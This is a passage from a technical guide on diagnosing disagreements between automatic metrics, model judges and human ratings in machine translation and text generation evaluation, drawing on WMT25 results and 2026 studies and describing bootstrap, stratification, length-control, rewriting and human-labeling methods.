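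A language identifier flagged 154 of the chosen translations as the wrong language, though nine were false alarms involving Indonesian. Of the 198 documents meant to be in Belarusian, 63 were in Ukrainian or Russian. The metrics had scored fluent text in a neighboring language higher than correct translations. XCOMET, a third learned metric, also failed to detect the problem.

Adding a penalty for the wrong language reduced the number of documents in the wrong language to zero. When the researchers switched the penalty off in the improved selector, 162 documents were in the wrong language and the average MetricX score improved slightly.

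### Automatic and human ranks at WMT25

The 2025 competition, WMT25, lets us compare automatic and human rankings of whole systems. The organizers published the automatic ranking first, in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025). Its combined score, AutoRank, averages the rescaled scores of five instruments. Two are judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, which score translations without a reference, using a prompt called GEMBA. The others are XCOMET, MetricX and CometKiwi. The organizers warned that the ranking might favor systems that rerank. They had included GEMBA partly to counter that bias, but some entrants had used GEMBA as a reward.

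Human raters then scored about 18 systems for each language pair, and *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. We calculated the median positions in the table from those results, counting only systems that people rated. The table covers 14 language pairs and leaves out the two for which AutoRank was just a lexical score, chrF++.

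| System | Median automatic position | Median human position |
|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 3 |
| CommandA-WMT | 5 | 8 |
| Claude 4 | 11.5 | 5.5 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all 14 language pairs, but human raters put it first only for Korean. Its developers had trained it with rewards from a larger version of XCOMET and from GEMBA running on DeepSeek V3. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues suggest that this explains the discrepancy. Shy was still the best entry in ten language pairs in the track for open models of at most 20 billion parameters.

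Its biggest fall, from first to 12th for Egyptian Arabic, probably has a different main cause. Systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the dialect, and metrics that don't account for the target language wouldn't detect that.

Claude 4 moved the furthest of these five. The organizers prompted it to translate and did no reranking. A system like this can lose places in an automatic ranking just because its rivals optimized for the metrics.

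Systems that reranked their candidates didn't always fall in the rankings. Algharb, which did so, rose from fourth place to first for English–Chinese. In2x also chose among candidates, and dropped from second to 12th for English–Japanese.

### Which instruments the tuned systems had moved

AutoRank hides differences between its five components. For English–Czech, the organizers' separate scores show where Shy's lead came from. The table also includes Laniqo, a small system that reranked its candidates. The last two columns count the pairs of systems that each instrument put in the opposite order to the human scores, first among all 19 rated systems and then among seven general-purpose models that the organizers had added. (Ties don't count as reversals, and higher MetricX scores are better here.)

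| Instrument | Shy | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Laniqo | Reversed pairs, all systems (of 170) | Reversed pairs, general models (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | 0.639 | 0.574 | 0.608 | 58 | 4 |
| CometKiwi | 0.658 | 0.633 | 0.643 | 63 | 2 |
| MetricX | −5.5 | −6.2 | −6.5 | 47 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 judge | 89.4 | 91.5 | 69.9 | 15 | 1 |
| Command A judge | 83.7 | 83.8 | 67.3 | 16 | 3 |
| Human raters | 87.1 | 88.7 | 66.1 | – | – |

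All three learned metrics ranked Shy above Gemini, although only XCOMET is closely related to any of the rewards listed in the findings. Both judges and the human scores ranked Gemini higher, even though Shy's developers had used the same judging prompt with another model. In this case, using the same prompt with a different model gave a more independent check than using a different learned metric.

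Laniqo is a more extreme case. XCOMET ranked it second of the 19 systems, the GPT-4.1 judge ranked it last, and its human score put it 17th.

The last two columns suggest that tuning caused many of the metrics' errors. XCOMET reversed 34% of all pairs but 19% of pairs of general models, and CometKiwi reversed 37% and 10%. If the metrics were generally inaccurate for Czech, we would expect about as many errors on the general models. But seven models is a small sample, and the metrics might score small specialized systems too highly for some other reason. One annotator also did all the human scoring for English–Czech, so these counts partly reflect one person's taste.

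CommandA-WMT allows a closer comparison. It is a version of Cohere's Command A that had extra training for the competition and chose among candidate translations. People rated both versions in seven of the 14 language pairs. The tuned version did better on AutoRank in all seven and got higher human scores in five, so the tuning seems to have produced some real improvement.

The untuned version was slightly better for Czech–German, at 86.8 against 85.6, and far better for Egyptian Arabic, at 74.0 against 34.6. For Egyptian Arabic, GPT-4.1 was the only one of the five instruments to score the untuned version higher. The three metrics scored the tuned version higher, as did the Command A judge, which was scoring versions of its own model.

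### What changed at WMT26

At WMT25, the organizers also used AutoRank to choose which systems people would rate, so a good system that the metrics underrated might never have been rated by people. For 2026, the organizers planned human evaluation for every entry except obviously broken ones and ruled out a preliminary automatic ranking (WMT, 2026), so there is no 2026 AutoRank to compare with the human ranks.

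A few entrants published their own rankings. The judge in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) placed the systems Wayfinder, Lumen and GPT-5.5 near the top, but its developers had no human scores to compare with its ranking.

Kanojia and colleagues entered their selected translations in the competition, so those translations have human scores. Their final selector used mainly MetricX, with the language penalty. The entry matched the strongest systems where the selector kept a candidate from a frontier model, but scored up to 17 points lower on a 100-point scale where it didn't.

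The selector often passed over the frontier models. It chose 809 translations from TranslateGemma, an open model that had one candidate per document, and 764 from GPT-5.5, which had up to five. Kanojia and colleagues warn that developers may have tuned candidate systems on the same family of metrics that a selector uses. That could explain some of TranslateGemma's success.

### Held-out instruments

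The most direct remedy is to evaluate with a held-out instrument, one that the developers didn't use for training, filtering, reranking or choosing between versions. A public instrument is hard to keep held out for long. GEMBA, for example, was first used as a counterweight in AutoRank and later as a reward for some of the systems it scored.

Developers are now moving from learned metrics to judges. For *North Small Translate* (2026), Cohere used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge because XCOMET and MetricX no longer correlated well with human evaluation. *Hy-MT3* (2026) introduces its own judge, TransRubric, and uses it as the primary metric. Its validation on WMT26 data is good evidence of how TransRubric ranks other teams' systems. But if a team also uses its judge to choose between versions of its own model, it favors versions that the judge overrates, and the earlier validation doesn't show how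 accurate the judge's score is for the chosen version.

Holding an instrument out of tuning isn't enough if it shares the errors of the one that the developers used. Developers train XCOMET, MetricX and CometKiwi to imitate human ratings of translations, and the English–Czech scores suggest that all three also overrate similar outputs. A high correlation between two instruments doesn't show that they share errors, because two accurate instruments would also correlate. In Kanojia and colleagues' pool of candidates, the three metrics correlated at 0.79 to 0.87, mainly because they all separated usable translations from broken ones. To estimate ρ, an evaluator needs human scores for the same outputs to check whether the two instruments differ from those scores in the same direction. Judges can share errors too, as Han and Kim's did.

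BLEU has no training data to share with a learned metric, but it can still favor a system tuned toward that metric because it depends on references. WMT states that any references for 2026 consist of machine translations that people have edited or that a program has selected and reviewed. If MetricX helped select a reference, BLEU gives higher scores to outputs that resemble translations MetricX scores highly. BLEU also favors systems built on the model that wrote the reference.

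### Ensembles and disclosure

An ensemble averages several instruments so that their errors cancel, which works only to the extent that those errors are independent. If a developer reranks 16 candidates with one of five instruments, two others share its errors exactly, and the remaining two have independent errors, the average of all five rises by 2.0, but only 1.25 of that is real improvement. AutoRank had a similar makeup, with three learned metrics and two judges. On the WMT25 data, Kanojia and colleagues found that a combination of three learned metrics ranked systems slightly worse than MetricX alone, with a τ of 0.26 against 0.29.

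Averaging also hides the difference between the instruments. In the example, three instruments would show a gain of 2.5 and two would show a gain of 1.25. A reader learns more from those two figures than from the average of 2.0.

Readers need to know which instruments the developers used to interpret the gap. The WMT25 findings list whether each team reranked, but usually not which metric it used. For 2026, WMT required entrants to complete a questionnaire about each system. The most useful disclosure would include the instrument and its version, the stage at which the developers used it, the number of candidates, and scores for the same system without reranking. Readers could then compare the gain from reranking on the instrument used to choose the outputs with the gain on an instrument that wasn't used.

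## Testing whether a disagreement is real and what causes it

An evaluator who finds a reversal can narrow down its cause with five tests. The early ones take little work because they mostly reuse existing scores, and they may end the investigation, since a reversal within the range of noise needs no explanation.

### Noise

The paired bootstrap estimates how much ΔL and ΔJ would vary if the evaluator had happened to pick other test inputs of the same kind. With n inputs, it works like this:

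1. Draw n inputs at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Calculate ΔL and ΔJ on the drawn inputs, using both systems' outputs for each one.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the values for each difference form its confidence interval.

If the two intervals lie on opposite sides of zero, the reversal is unlikely to come from the choice of inputs. If one interval includes zero, only one instrument has detected a difference, which is a much weaker conflict.

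Drawing the same inputs for both systems narrows the intervals, because a hard input lowers both systems' scores and its effect mostly cancels out in the difference. Suppose each system's ROUGE scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 across 500 inputs, and the scores correlate at 0.7 between systems. The margin of error for the difference is then about 0.014 with pairing and 0.025 without it, so a lead of 0.02 would be significant only with pairing.

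For BLEU, the evaluator has to recalculate the pooled score for every draw instead of averaging scores for single outputs. If several inputs come from one document, the evaluator should draw whole documents, because outputs for neighboring passages tend to be similar in quality.

A judge's random changes of verdict already affect its scores, so the bootstrap interval accounts for them even if the judge ran only once. Repeated runs show how much of the interval's width comes from these changes. Suppose the real gap between two systems' ratings has a standard deviation of 0.7 across inputs, and repeated ratings of the same output have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the rating errors are independent, the gap measured from one rating per output has a standard deviation of about 1.0, so averaging many ratings per output would narrow the interval by up to about 30%.

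| Plan | Judgments per system | Standard error of ΔJ |
|---|---|---|
| 200 inputs, one run | 200 | 0.070 |
| 200 inputs, five runs | 1,000 | 0.054 |
| 1,000 inputs, one run | 1,000 | 0.031 |

If the evaluator can get new inputs, they are therefore a better use of the budget than repeats. A few repeats on a sample are enough to measure the judge's own noise.

Repeating the same prompt also doesn't show how much results vary with the prompt's wording, which is a larger source of variation. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had judges assess pairs of Russian translations of 300 English texts. In three runs of one setup, GPT-5.2 picked the translation that experts had scored higher in 61.0% to 62.3% of pairs. Across eight different prompts, the figure ranged from 55.0% to 63.0%. Each percentage has a standard error of almost three points, so sampling explains some of the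 spread. Still, an evaluator should try at least one other wording before concluding that the judge has a stable preference.

A study of customer-support models shows that a reversal between a metric and a judge can occur without a real disagreement. In *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, training either a separate copy for each task or one copy on all tasks. For the last row of the table, they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The scores are averages over text-generation tasks, and the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rated outputs from 1 to 5.

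| Version of Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-1, company data | Judge, company data | ROUGE-1, public data | Judge, public data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 45.8 | 3.51 | 38.8 | 3.92 |
| One copy per task | 66.0 | 4.38 | 45.0 | 4.11 |
| One copy for all tasks | 64.3 | 4.39 | 44.9 | 4.14 |
| One copy for all tasks, LoRA | 62.3 | 4.32 | 44.6 | 4.15 |

On the company data, the separate copies score 1.7 points higher than the single copy on ROUGE but 0.01 lower in the judge's ratings, which is no real difference. If the paired differences in ratings have a standard deviation of 0.7, as in the example above, a difference of 0.01 would need about 19,000 inputs to reach significance. The two company tasks that the paper classes as generation, action items and meeting summaries, have 1,571 test inputs in total.

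Even the ROUGE lead is doubtful. On single tasks, the separate copies lead by 0.2 points on action items and 0.5 on meeting summaries, so the average lead should be about 0.35. The paper's combined figures give a lead of 1.7, and Laskar and colleagues don't explain the difference. The average may include a third task, in which the model names the purpose of a call and explains its choice.

On the public data, ROUGE and the judge rank the three fine-tuned versions in exactly opposite orders, but the versions differ by at most 0.4 ROUGE points and 0.04 rating points. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these averages. The evidence does support the conclusion that fine-tuning helped, because ROUGE-1, BERTScore and the judge all score every fine-tuned version above the original on both sets of data.

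A statistically significant difference can still be wrong. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic instruments with human ratings of about 20 translation systems per language pair. It pooled 14 language pairs to estimate how large a gap between two systems must be for an 80% chance that it is statistically significant on the instrument itself, and how large for an 80% chance that raters significantly prefer the same system.

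| Instrument | Gap significant on the instrument | Gap confirmed by raters |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| COMET-22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 |
| GPT-4.1 judge | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| Claude 4 judge | 1.1 | 3.7 |

For every instrument in the table, the gap that raters confirm is three to four times as large as the gap needed for statistical significance. A BLEU lead of 1.5 would usually pass a significance test, but it is well below the level at which raters can be expected to agree. Lavie and colleagues warn against using these thresholds in place of significance tests or human evaluation. The significance thresholds in the first column would also shrink with a larger test set.

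### The mix of items

The average scores from a metric and a model judge can conflict even when the two agree about every type of input. In a hypothetical test set, 80 inputs call for a short answer and 20 call for a long report.

| Inputs | S: lexical score | T: lexical score | S: judge's rating | T: judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 short answers | 0.60 | 0.50 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| 20 long reports | 0.20 | 0.25 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
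| All 100 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 3.88 | 4.00 |

The lexical score and the judge both rank S higher on short answers and T higher on long reports. But the lexical score has a larger gap on short answers and the judge has a larger gap on reports, so the overall lexical average favors S while the judge's favors T. This happens only when short answers make up between 33% and 91% of the test set. Above 91%, both averages favor S, and below 33%, both favor T.

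To test for this, the evaluator splits the inputs by type, calculates ΔL and ΔJ for each group, and weights each group by how often that type will occur in use. If the instruments agree within the groups, neither is necessarily wrong, and the evaluator needs to find out which inputs the product will receive. The evaluator should choose the groups before looking at the scores, because among 20 small groups, a few will show almost any pattern by chance.

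Pooling can unintentionally change the mix. BLEU's pooled counts give a long output more weight than a short one, whereas a judge's average weights all outputs equally. Missing scores can also change the mix. If S and T have scores for the same inputs, a system that leads in every group must also lead overall. It may not if one system refused some questions or the judge's replies about some outputs were unreadable, because the two systems' averages then cover different inputs. The simplest fix is to drop those inputs for both systems and report how many there were.

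In the customer-support study, training separate copies raised average ROUGE-1 on the public data from 38.8 to 45.0, but the question-answering score fell from 49.0 to 39.6. That task had only 200 training examples, all simulated, while experts had written the test questions. Laskar and colleagues report the judge's scores only as averages, so we can't tell whether the judge also rated the question-answering responses lower.

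Averaging also matters because an instrument can compare systems well but single outputs poorly. Lavie and colleagues measured both. Their system-level figure is higher when the instrument's scores and the raters' scores lead to the same conclusion about a pair of systems, with similar confidence. Their item-level figure is the share of pairs of translations of the same text for which the instrument's result matches the rater's, whether that result is a preference for one translation or a tie.

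| Instrument | Compares the translation with | System level | Item level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 judge | Source | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 judge | Source | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| TASER judge (o3) | Source | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| TASER judge (o3) with reference | Source and reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| YiSi-1 | Reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Reference | 0.770 | 0.543 |
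| Sentinel-cand | Nothing | 0.572 | 0.494 |

The strongest judges were better at comparing systems than chrF, BLEU and YiSi-1 (which matches embeddings, like BERTScore), but all three metrics were better than the GPT-4.1 judge at evaluating single translations. On single translations, GPT-4.1 did no better than Sentinel-cand, a metric deliberately given only the translation and nothing to check it against.

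Both results can be true because independent errors cancel in an average. Suppose a judge's ratings favor the better system by a tenth of a standard deviation, with normally distributed errors. The judge will then rate the better system's output higher on about 54% of inputs, but its average over 400 inputs will favor the better system 98% of the time. So an evaluator can't settle a system-level reversal by showing that one of the instruments is often wrong about single outputs.

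The judges did worse at the item level partly because they lacked evidence. Giving TASER the reference raised its item-level score from 0.499 to 0.549, almost as high as chrF's. Lavie and colleagues couldn't fully explain the rest of the gap, but they suggest that harder and longer source texts, fewer texts per language pair and a wider range of languages may have contributed.

Newer judges do better on single outputs. In Popov and colleagues' study, a judge that merges the findings of three models agreed with experts about which translation was better in 69.3% of pairs. GPT-5.4 with an older prompt agreed in 57.3%, and another expert in 75.3%. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report in *CompactQE* that even open-weight models with under 30 billion parameters now agree closely with people at system level. For 2026, WMT also planned to show human raters three translations at once, which may alter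 the item-level results.

### Length and a floor for chance

A score means little unless we know what an irrelevant answer would score. To find this floor, the evaluator pairs each answer with the wrong question and scores it again. Each system's style and answer lengths stay the same, but the content no longer matches the question.

In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) had five small open-weight models each answer 11,528 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit, then compared the answers with the replies people had posted. Three judge models also rated the answers to 1,000 of the questions for relevance to the question and for how well they reflected the posted replies.

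The models' average BERTScore F1 of 85.3% to 86.6% looks much less impressive against the floor of 84.2%, the average for mismatched answers. The gap was larger for cosine similarity, which compares one embedding of the whole answer with one of the whole reply. Real answers averaged about 29% and mismatched ones about 5%.

The next table gives the gap between real and mismatched answers and the largest gap between any two of the five models, both in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

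| Instrument | Real vs mismatched answers | Largest gap between models | Same gap, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | About 2 | Under 0.1 | – |
| BERTScore precision | About 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Judges, relevance | 3.2 to 3.5 | 0.40 to 0.57 | – |
| Judges, match with replies | 2.0 to 2.4 | 0.10 to 0.16 | – |

Cosine similarity identified real answers easily but gave all five models nearly the same score. BERTScore precision seemed to separate the models, but it ranked them almost exactly by average answer length, from shortest to longest. The prompt limited every model to under 50 words, yet the averages ranged from 12 words for Qwen2.5 to 33 for Llama 3.1.

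The judges, by contrast, gave higher relevance ratings to models that wrote longer answers. BERTScore precision and the judges would therefore disagree about a terse model and a wordy one, and length could explain both preferences. But the relevance prompt asked how completely an answer addressed the question, so the longer answers may have deserved some of their higher ratings.

To adjust for length, Krishnappa and colleagues pooled all the answers and fitted a straight line that predicts the score from the number of words. If b is the slope of the line and w the average length for each system, then

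adjusted ΔL = ΔL − b × (wS − wT)

This reduced the largest gap in BERTScore precision from 0.63 to 0.09, but it barely changed the gap for MoverScore, another embedding metric, which went from 0.37 to 0.34. The adjustment therefore doesn't remove every difference, but it can remove a real one. Suppose S averages 30 words and T averages 15, with a standard deviation of 5 words within each system. S scores 0.10 lower because its answers are worse, and length has no effect on the score. Because the worse system writes longer answers, the pooled line still slopes downward, and the adjustment removes 0.07 of the 0.10.

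A safer method fits one common slope but gives each system its own starting level. The slope then comes only from comparing long and short answers by the same system, and the difference between the starting levels is the adjusted ΔL, which stays at 0.10 in the example. If the two systems' lengths hardly overlap, this method extrapolates to lengths that one of them never produced, so the evaluator would do better to generate new answers of similar length.

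The floor, or the score on mismatched answers, can differ between systems, and averaging it across them hides the difference. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 had almost the same ROUGE-1 on real answers in this study, at 23.7 and 23.4. On mismatched answers, Llama scored about 17 and Qwen about 13, probably because longer answers share more common words with any text. Qwen was about 11 points above its floor and Llama only about 6. If a system keeps its lead when the answers belong to other questions, that lead can't come from answering the questions well.

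Scores above the floor show only that an instrument responds to whether an answer is on topic, because a false answer to the right question would also score above it. The same problem affects the judges' agreement with one another. Krippendorff's alpha was at least 0.85, but the calculation included mismatched answers, which all three judges rated close to 1. We can't infer from it whether they would agree on which of two real answers is better.

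Krishnappa and colleagues also had no human ranking of the models. The five may be close in quality, in which case failing to separate them isn't a flaw in the instrument. Repeating the test with a much stronger or weaker model would help show whether the models are too similar or the instrument is too insensitive.

### Controlled rewriting

Regression can only adjust for differences that the evaluator measured, but editing the outputs lets the evaluator test a suspected cause directly. The evaluator takes a sample of outputs and makes two altered copies of each, one that changes the style but keeps the facts, and one that removes or corrupts a fact but keeps the style. The metric and the judge then score all three versions.

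Soumik, Fox and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all used edits of this kind. In translation, researchers submit sets of deliberately difficult examples to WMT. Lavie and colleagues report that these sets showed that some instruments gave credit to fluent text with irrelevant meaning.

To test whether style explains a reversal, the evaluator can swap the two systems' styles. In an invented example, S writes plain prose and T uses headings and bullet points. A rewriter reformats S's answers with headings and bullet points and rewrites T's as plain prose.

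| Content | Plain: lexical score | Plain: judge | Formatted: lexical score | Formatted: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From S | 0.42 | 3.9 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| From T | 0.40 | 3.6 | 0.36 | 4.0 |

In the original comparison, S in plain prose scores 0.42 on the lexical metric and 3.9 from the judge, while T with formatting scores 0.36 and 4.0, so the metric and the judge rank them in opposite orders. When the style is the same, S scores higher on both. Formatting distorted both original differences in content. It raises the judge's rating by 0.4, enough to hide S's lead of 0.3, and lowers the lexical score by 0.04, which accounts for two thirds of S's original lexical lead of 0.06.

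Removing a fact also needs a control, because it shortens the text. The evaluator can cut the same number of words from another copy without losing any required content. If the lexical score falls equally for both cuts, the drop is due to length rather than the missing fact.

The main risk is that the rewriter changes more than it should. A model asked to adjust the tone may drop a qualification or correct an error, so someone has to check a sample of the rewrites for changes in content. If the rewriter and the judge belong to the same model family, the judge may also favor the edited texts because they resemble its own writing. Readers may care about style too, so a preference for bullet points is a fault when the judge is rating accuracy but may be appropriate when it is rating how easily people can use the text.

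Instead of changing the output, the evaluator can change the other inputs to the metric or judge. For a lexical score, that means rewording or replacing the reference. If S's lead disappears, it depended on the original reference's wording. Lexical scores are also less reliable when the reference is poor. Lavie and colleagues compared five language pairs in which raters ranked the reference above every system with three in which they ranked several systems above the reference. In the second group, system-level agreement with raters was about 0.15 lower for BLEU and chrF, but only 0.03 lower for the GPT-4.1 judge. Those language pairs differ in other ways, so the reference may not explain the whole drop.

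To test a judge, the evaluator can hide the source. If the judge favors T just as strongly without it, the preference does not come from checking facts against the source.

### Several qualities measured by several methods

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several qualities with several methods and correlating every score with every other, which produces a table called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. In *Coordinates of Capability*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models. They write an observed result as the sum of a trait, a method effect and random error, which correspond to the q, b and e used earlier for reversals. They point out that reporting a single score on a leaderboard means assuming the method effect is close to zero.

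Suppose an evaluator uses two methods to measure coverage and faithfulness in 400 outputs from one system. The first is word overlap, which measures coverage by recall against the reference and faithfulness by precision against the source. The second is a model judge that rates each quality from 1 to 5. The correlations might be as follows.

| | Overlap: coverage | Overlap: faithfulness | Judge: coverage |
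|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap: faithfulness | 0.20 | | |
| Judge: coverage | 0.55 | 0.15 | |
| Judge: faithfulness | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

The two methods agree moderately on coverage (a correlation of 0.55) and weakly on faithfulness (0.30). The judge has little discriminant validity. Its coverage and faithfulness ratings correlate at 0.85, so they mostly reflect one overall impression. Its faithfulness rating correlates more strongly with the overlap measure of coverage (0.45) than with the overlap measure of faithfulness (0.30). If this judge ranked T higher for faithfulness, the evaluator would have little reason to think faithfulness was the cause.

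The table needs a fair number of outputs. With 100 outputs instead of 400, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.30 would run from 0.11 to 0.47, which includes the 0.45 it is supposed to differ from.

Correlations within one system can't reveal whether a method favors one system over another, so the evaluator should also tabulate the score differences between S and T under each method. Adding a third method, such as a checklist of facts, helps. The invented figures below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means that S scored higher.

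| Situation | Quality | Word overlap | Judge's ratings | Fact checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two qualities differ | Coverage | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Two qualities differ | Faithfulness | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Judge favors T | Coverage | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Judge favors T | Faithfulness | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.2 |

Comparing only the overlap score for coverage with the judge's rating for faithfulness gives +0.4 and −0.3 in both situations, so the full table is needed to tell them apart. When the systems differ in two qualities, the sign changes from one quality to the other, but all three methods give the same sign for each quality. The sign varies by method when the judge is biased.

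This only works if the methods don't share errors, and the learned metrics at WMT25 seemed to share them. A checklist answered by the judge being tested would have the same problem. With only two methods, the table can show that they conflict but not which is wrong, so the evaluator needs human labels.

Tuning appears as a method effect for particular systems, so the evaluator can look for it by leaving out systems that developers may have tuned, as in the English–Czech comparison. When Lavie and colleagues did this across 14 language pairs, keeping only general-purpose models and public translation services, COMET-22's system-level agreement with raters rose from 0.709 to 0.770. BLEU's barely changed (0.770 to 0.769), and the GPT-4.1 judge's fell slightly, from 0.849 to 0.840. This pattern is consistent with developers having tuned systems on COMET and related metrics. The check also requires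 human ratings.

### What each cause predicts

The table lists the results to expect from each cause if it acted alone. A real reversal can have more than one cause, as when formatting raises a judge's rating and lowers a lexical score, so its results may match parts of several rows. A dash means that the cause has no particular expected result.

| Cause | Bootstrap intervals | Groups of inputs | Length and floor | Rewriting | Qualities and methods |
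|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | At least one includes zero | Signs vary without a pattern | – | – | Differences near zero for at least one method |
| Mix of items | Both can exclude zero | Instruments agree within each group | – | – | Methods agree within each group |
| Faulty lexical score | Both exclude zero | Reversal persists where wording or length differs | Lexical lead shrinks if length is to blame | Style edits or a new reference change ΔL | Word overlap conflicts with the other methods |
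| Faulty judge | Both exclude zero | Reversal persists where style differs or evidence is missing | Judge's lead shrinks if length is to blame | Style edits change ΔJ, or fact edits don't | Judge conflicts with the other methods |
| Two different qualities | Both exclude zero | Reversal persists in most groups | Both leads remain | Each instrument responds to edits of its own quality | Sign depends on the quality, and methods agree |
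| Tuning | Both exclude zero | Reversal persists in most groups | Lead shrinks if tuning changed length | Removing learned habits lowers the tuned score but not the quality | Only the instrument used for tuning, and its relatives, favor the system |

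## Using human judgments to decide between the two

The tests described so far can narrow down the cause of a reversal, but most of them can't show which system's outputs are better. The developer needs human judgments for that. A developer with thousands of outputs may be able to afford only a few hundred labels, so it matters which outputs people label and how the developer combines those labels with the automatic scores.

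### Whom to ask and what to ask

Raters should work blind. For *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write programs that look for bugs in code, three annotators labeled every item independently, without seeing the judge's labels and reasons or the names of the models. This avoids the risk in the air traffic control and graph-to-text studies, where a rater could see the judge's scores or explanations and may have been influenced by them.

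The same rater should score both systems' outputs for an input, in random order. The rater's strictness then cancels out, as a judge's leniency does. In *GeopoliticalQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about intelligence reports, one of the three analysts was systematically stricter than the other two.

The question put to raters should name the quality the developer cares about, since an overall preference can reflect style as much as accuracy. Written reasons help show which quality a rater had in mind. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, annotators gave a one-line reason for every label and did not confer.

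A rating form can be simple and still name the quality being judged. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* compared rating schemes by how often evaluators recognized a human translation as better than machine translations. Student evaluators using MQM, a detailed scheme for marking individual errors, rated nearly 60% of the human translations no better than the machine ones. With best-worst scaling, in which evaluators only pick the best and worst of several texts, the students identified the human translation 80% to 100% of the time. This comparison counts every preference for a machine translation as a mistake, which it may not be. Evaluators with more expertise also did better. Expertise matters most where errors are hard to see, as when a fluent answer to a legal question applies the wrong rule.

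### Labeling the items in conflict

Suppose we use the lexical score and the judge separately to choose between S's and T's outputs on 1,000 test inputs. The choices match for 700 inputs and differ for 300. Raters label 60 of the 300, chosen at random, and agree with the judge on 42 and with the lexical score on 18. If the judge and the lexical score were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.3% of the time (two-sided sign test).

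This is an efficient way to find out which instrument is more accurate. On the other 700 inputs, the two are either both right or both wrong, so labels there can't change the difference between them. The judge's lead in accuracy over the whole test set is

0.30 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.12

or 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 19.

The 60 labels don't show that the judge is accurate, because they contain no information about the 700 inputs on which the metric and the judge may both be wrong.

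| Raters side with both instruments on | Judge's accuracy | Lexical score's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of the 700 inputs | 88% | 76% |
| 80% | 77% | 65% |
| 50% | 56% | 44% |
| 30% | 42% | 30% |

The judge's lead is 12 points in every row, but in the last row the judge is less accurate than a coin toss. So raters also need to label some of the inputs on which the instruments agree. Suppose they label 40 of these 700 inputs and agree with the instruments on 32, or 80%. Each labeled conflict represents 300/60 = 5 inputs, and each labeled agreement represents 700/40 = 17.5. With these weights, the judge's accuracy is 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 77%, and the lexical score's is 65%.

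Without the weights, the judge's lead doubles to 24 points, because it is right on 74 of the 100 labeled inputs and the lexical score is right on 50. The weights matter even more when the developer uses the same labels to compare S with T. If raters prefer T on 39 of the 60 conflicts and 16 of the 40 agreements, T wins 55 of the 100 labeled inputs. But its weighted share is 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 47.5%, which puts S slightly ahead. The margin of error is about 11 points, so the labels don't establish which system is better. The unweighted count is still biased, and a larger sample with the same proportions of conflicts and agreements wouldn't correct it.

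The effect of weighting depends on how the researchers chose the items. The effect was small in *Jawboning the Fed* (2026), which classified articles about political pressure on the US central bank. The human raters' majority label matched the models' majority label on 78.8% of the sample before weighting and 81% after.

Choosing items by the model's own label can make the model look better than it is. *The As-If Machine* (2026) checked a model's labels on 200 survey responses, half of them chosen partly by those labels. On the 100 chosen at random, the model agreed less with the two raters (kappa 0.71 and 0.66) than on the full set. Each rater found only 9 to 13 positive cases among those 100, so the estimates are imprecise. Choosing only cases of conflict, as Janiak and colleagues did, can make an instrument look worse than it is.

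Sampling in groups is still worthwhile if the weights are right. *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, 2026) proposes using it to reduce the number of human labels needed to check a model's ratings of search results.

Conflicts can also expose a badly defined criterion. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had six models label 6,595 utterances from tutoring sessions, using an early version of the experts' codebook (the written definitions of each label). Experts then labeled utterances on which the models strongly disagreed and explained their reasons, and a model used those explanations to rewrite the codebook. Models matched the experts' consensus labels 64.9% of the time with the new codebook, compared with 57.8% with the version the experts had spent six months developing.

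A developer who has used a set of labels to improve a judge's prompt can't also use them to test the judge, because the prompt now fits those particular items. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises tuning the judge on entirely separate data.

### Where both instruments depart from people

Literary translation shows why items on which the metric and the model judge agree also need human labels, since both may be wrong. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) cites a systematic review in which seven studies reported both word-overlap metrics and judgments by experts or readers. The two broadly agreed in only one of those studies. The paper also cites evidence that learned metrics prefer literal renderings of idioms and that model judges may penalize creative solutions.

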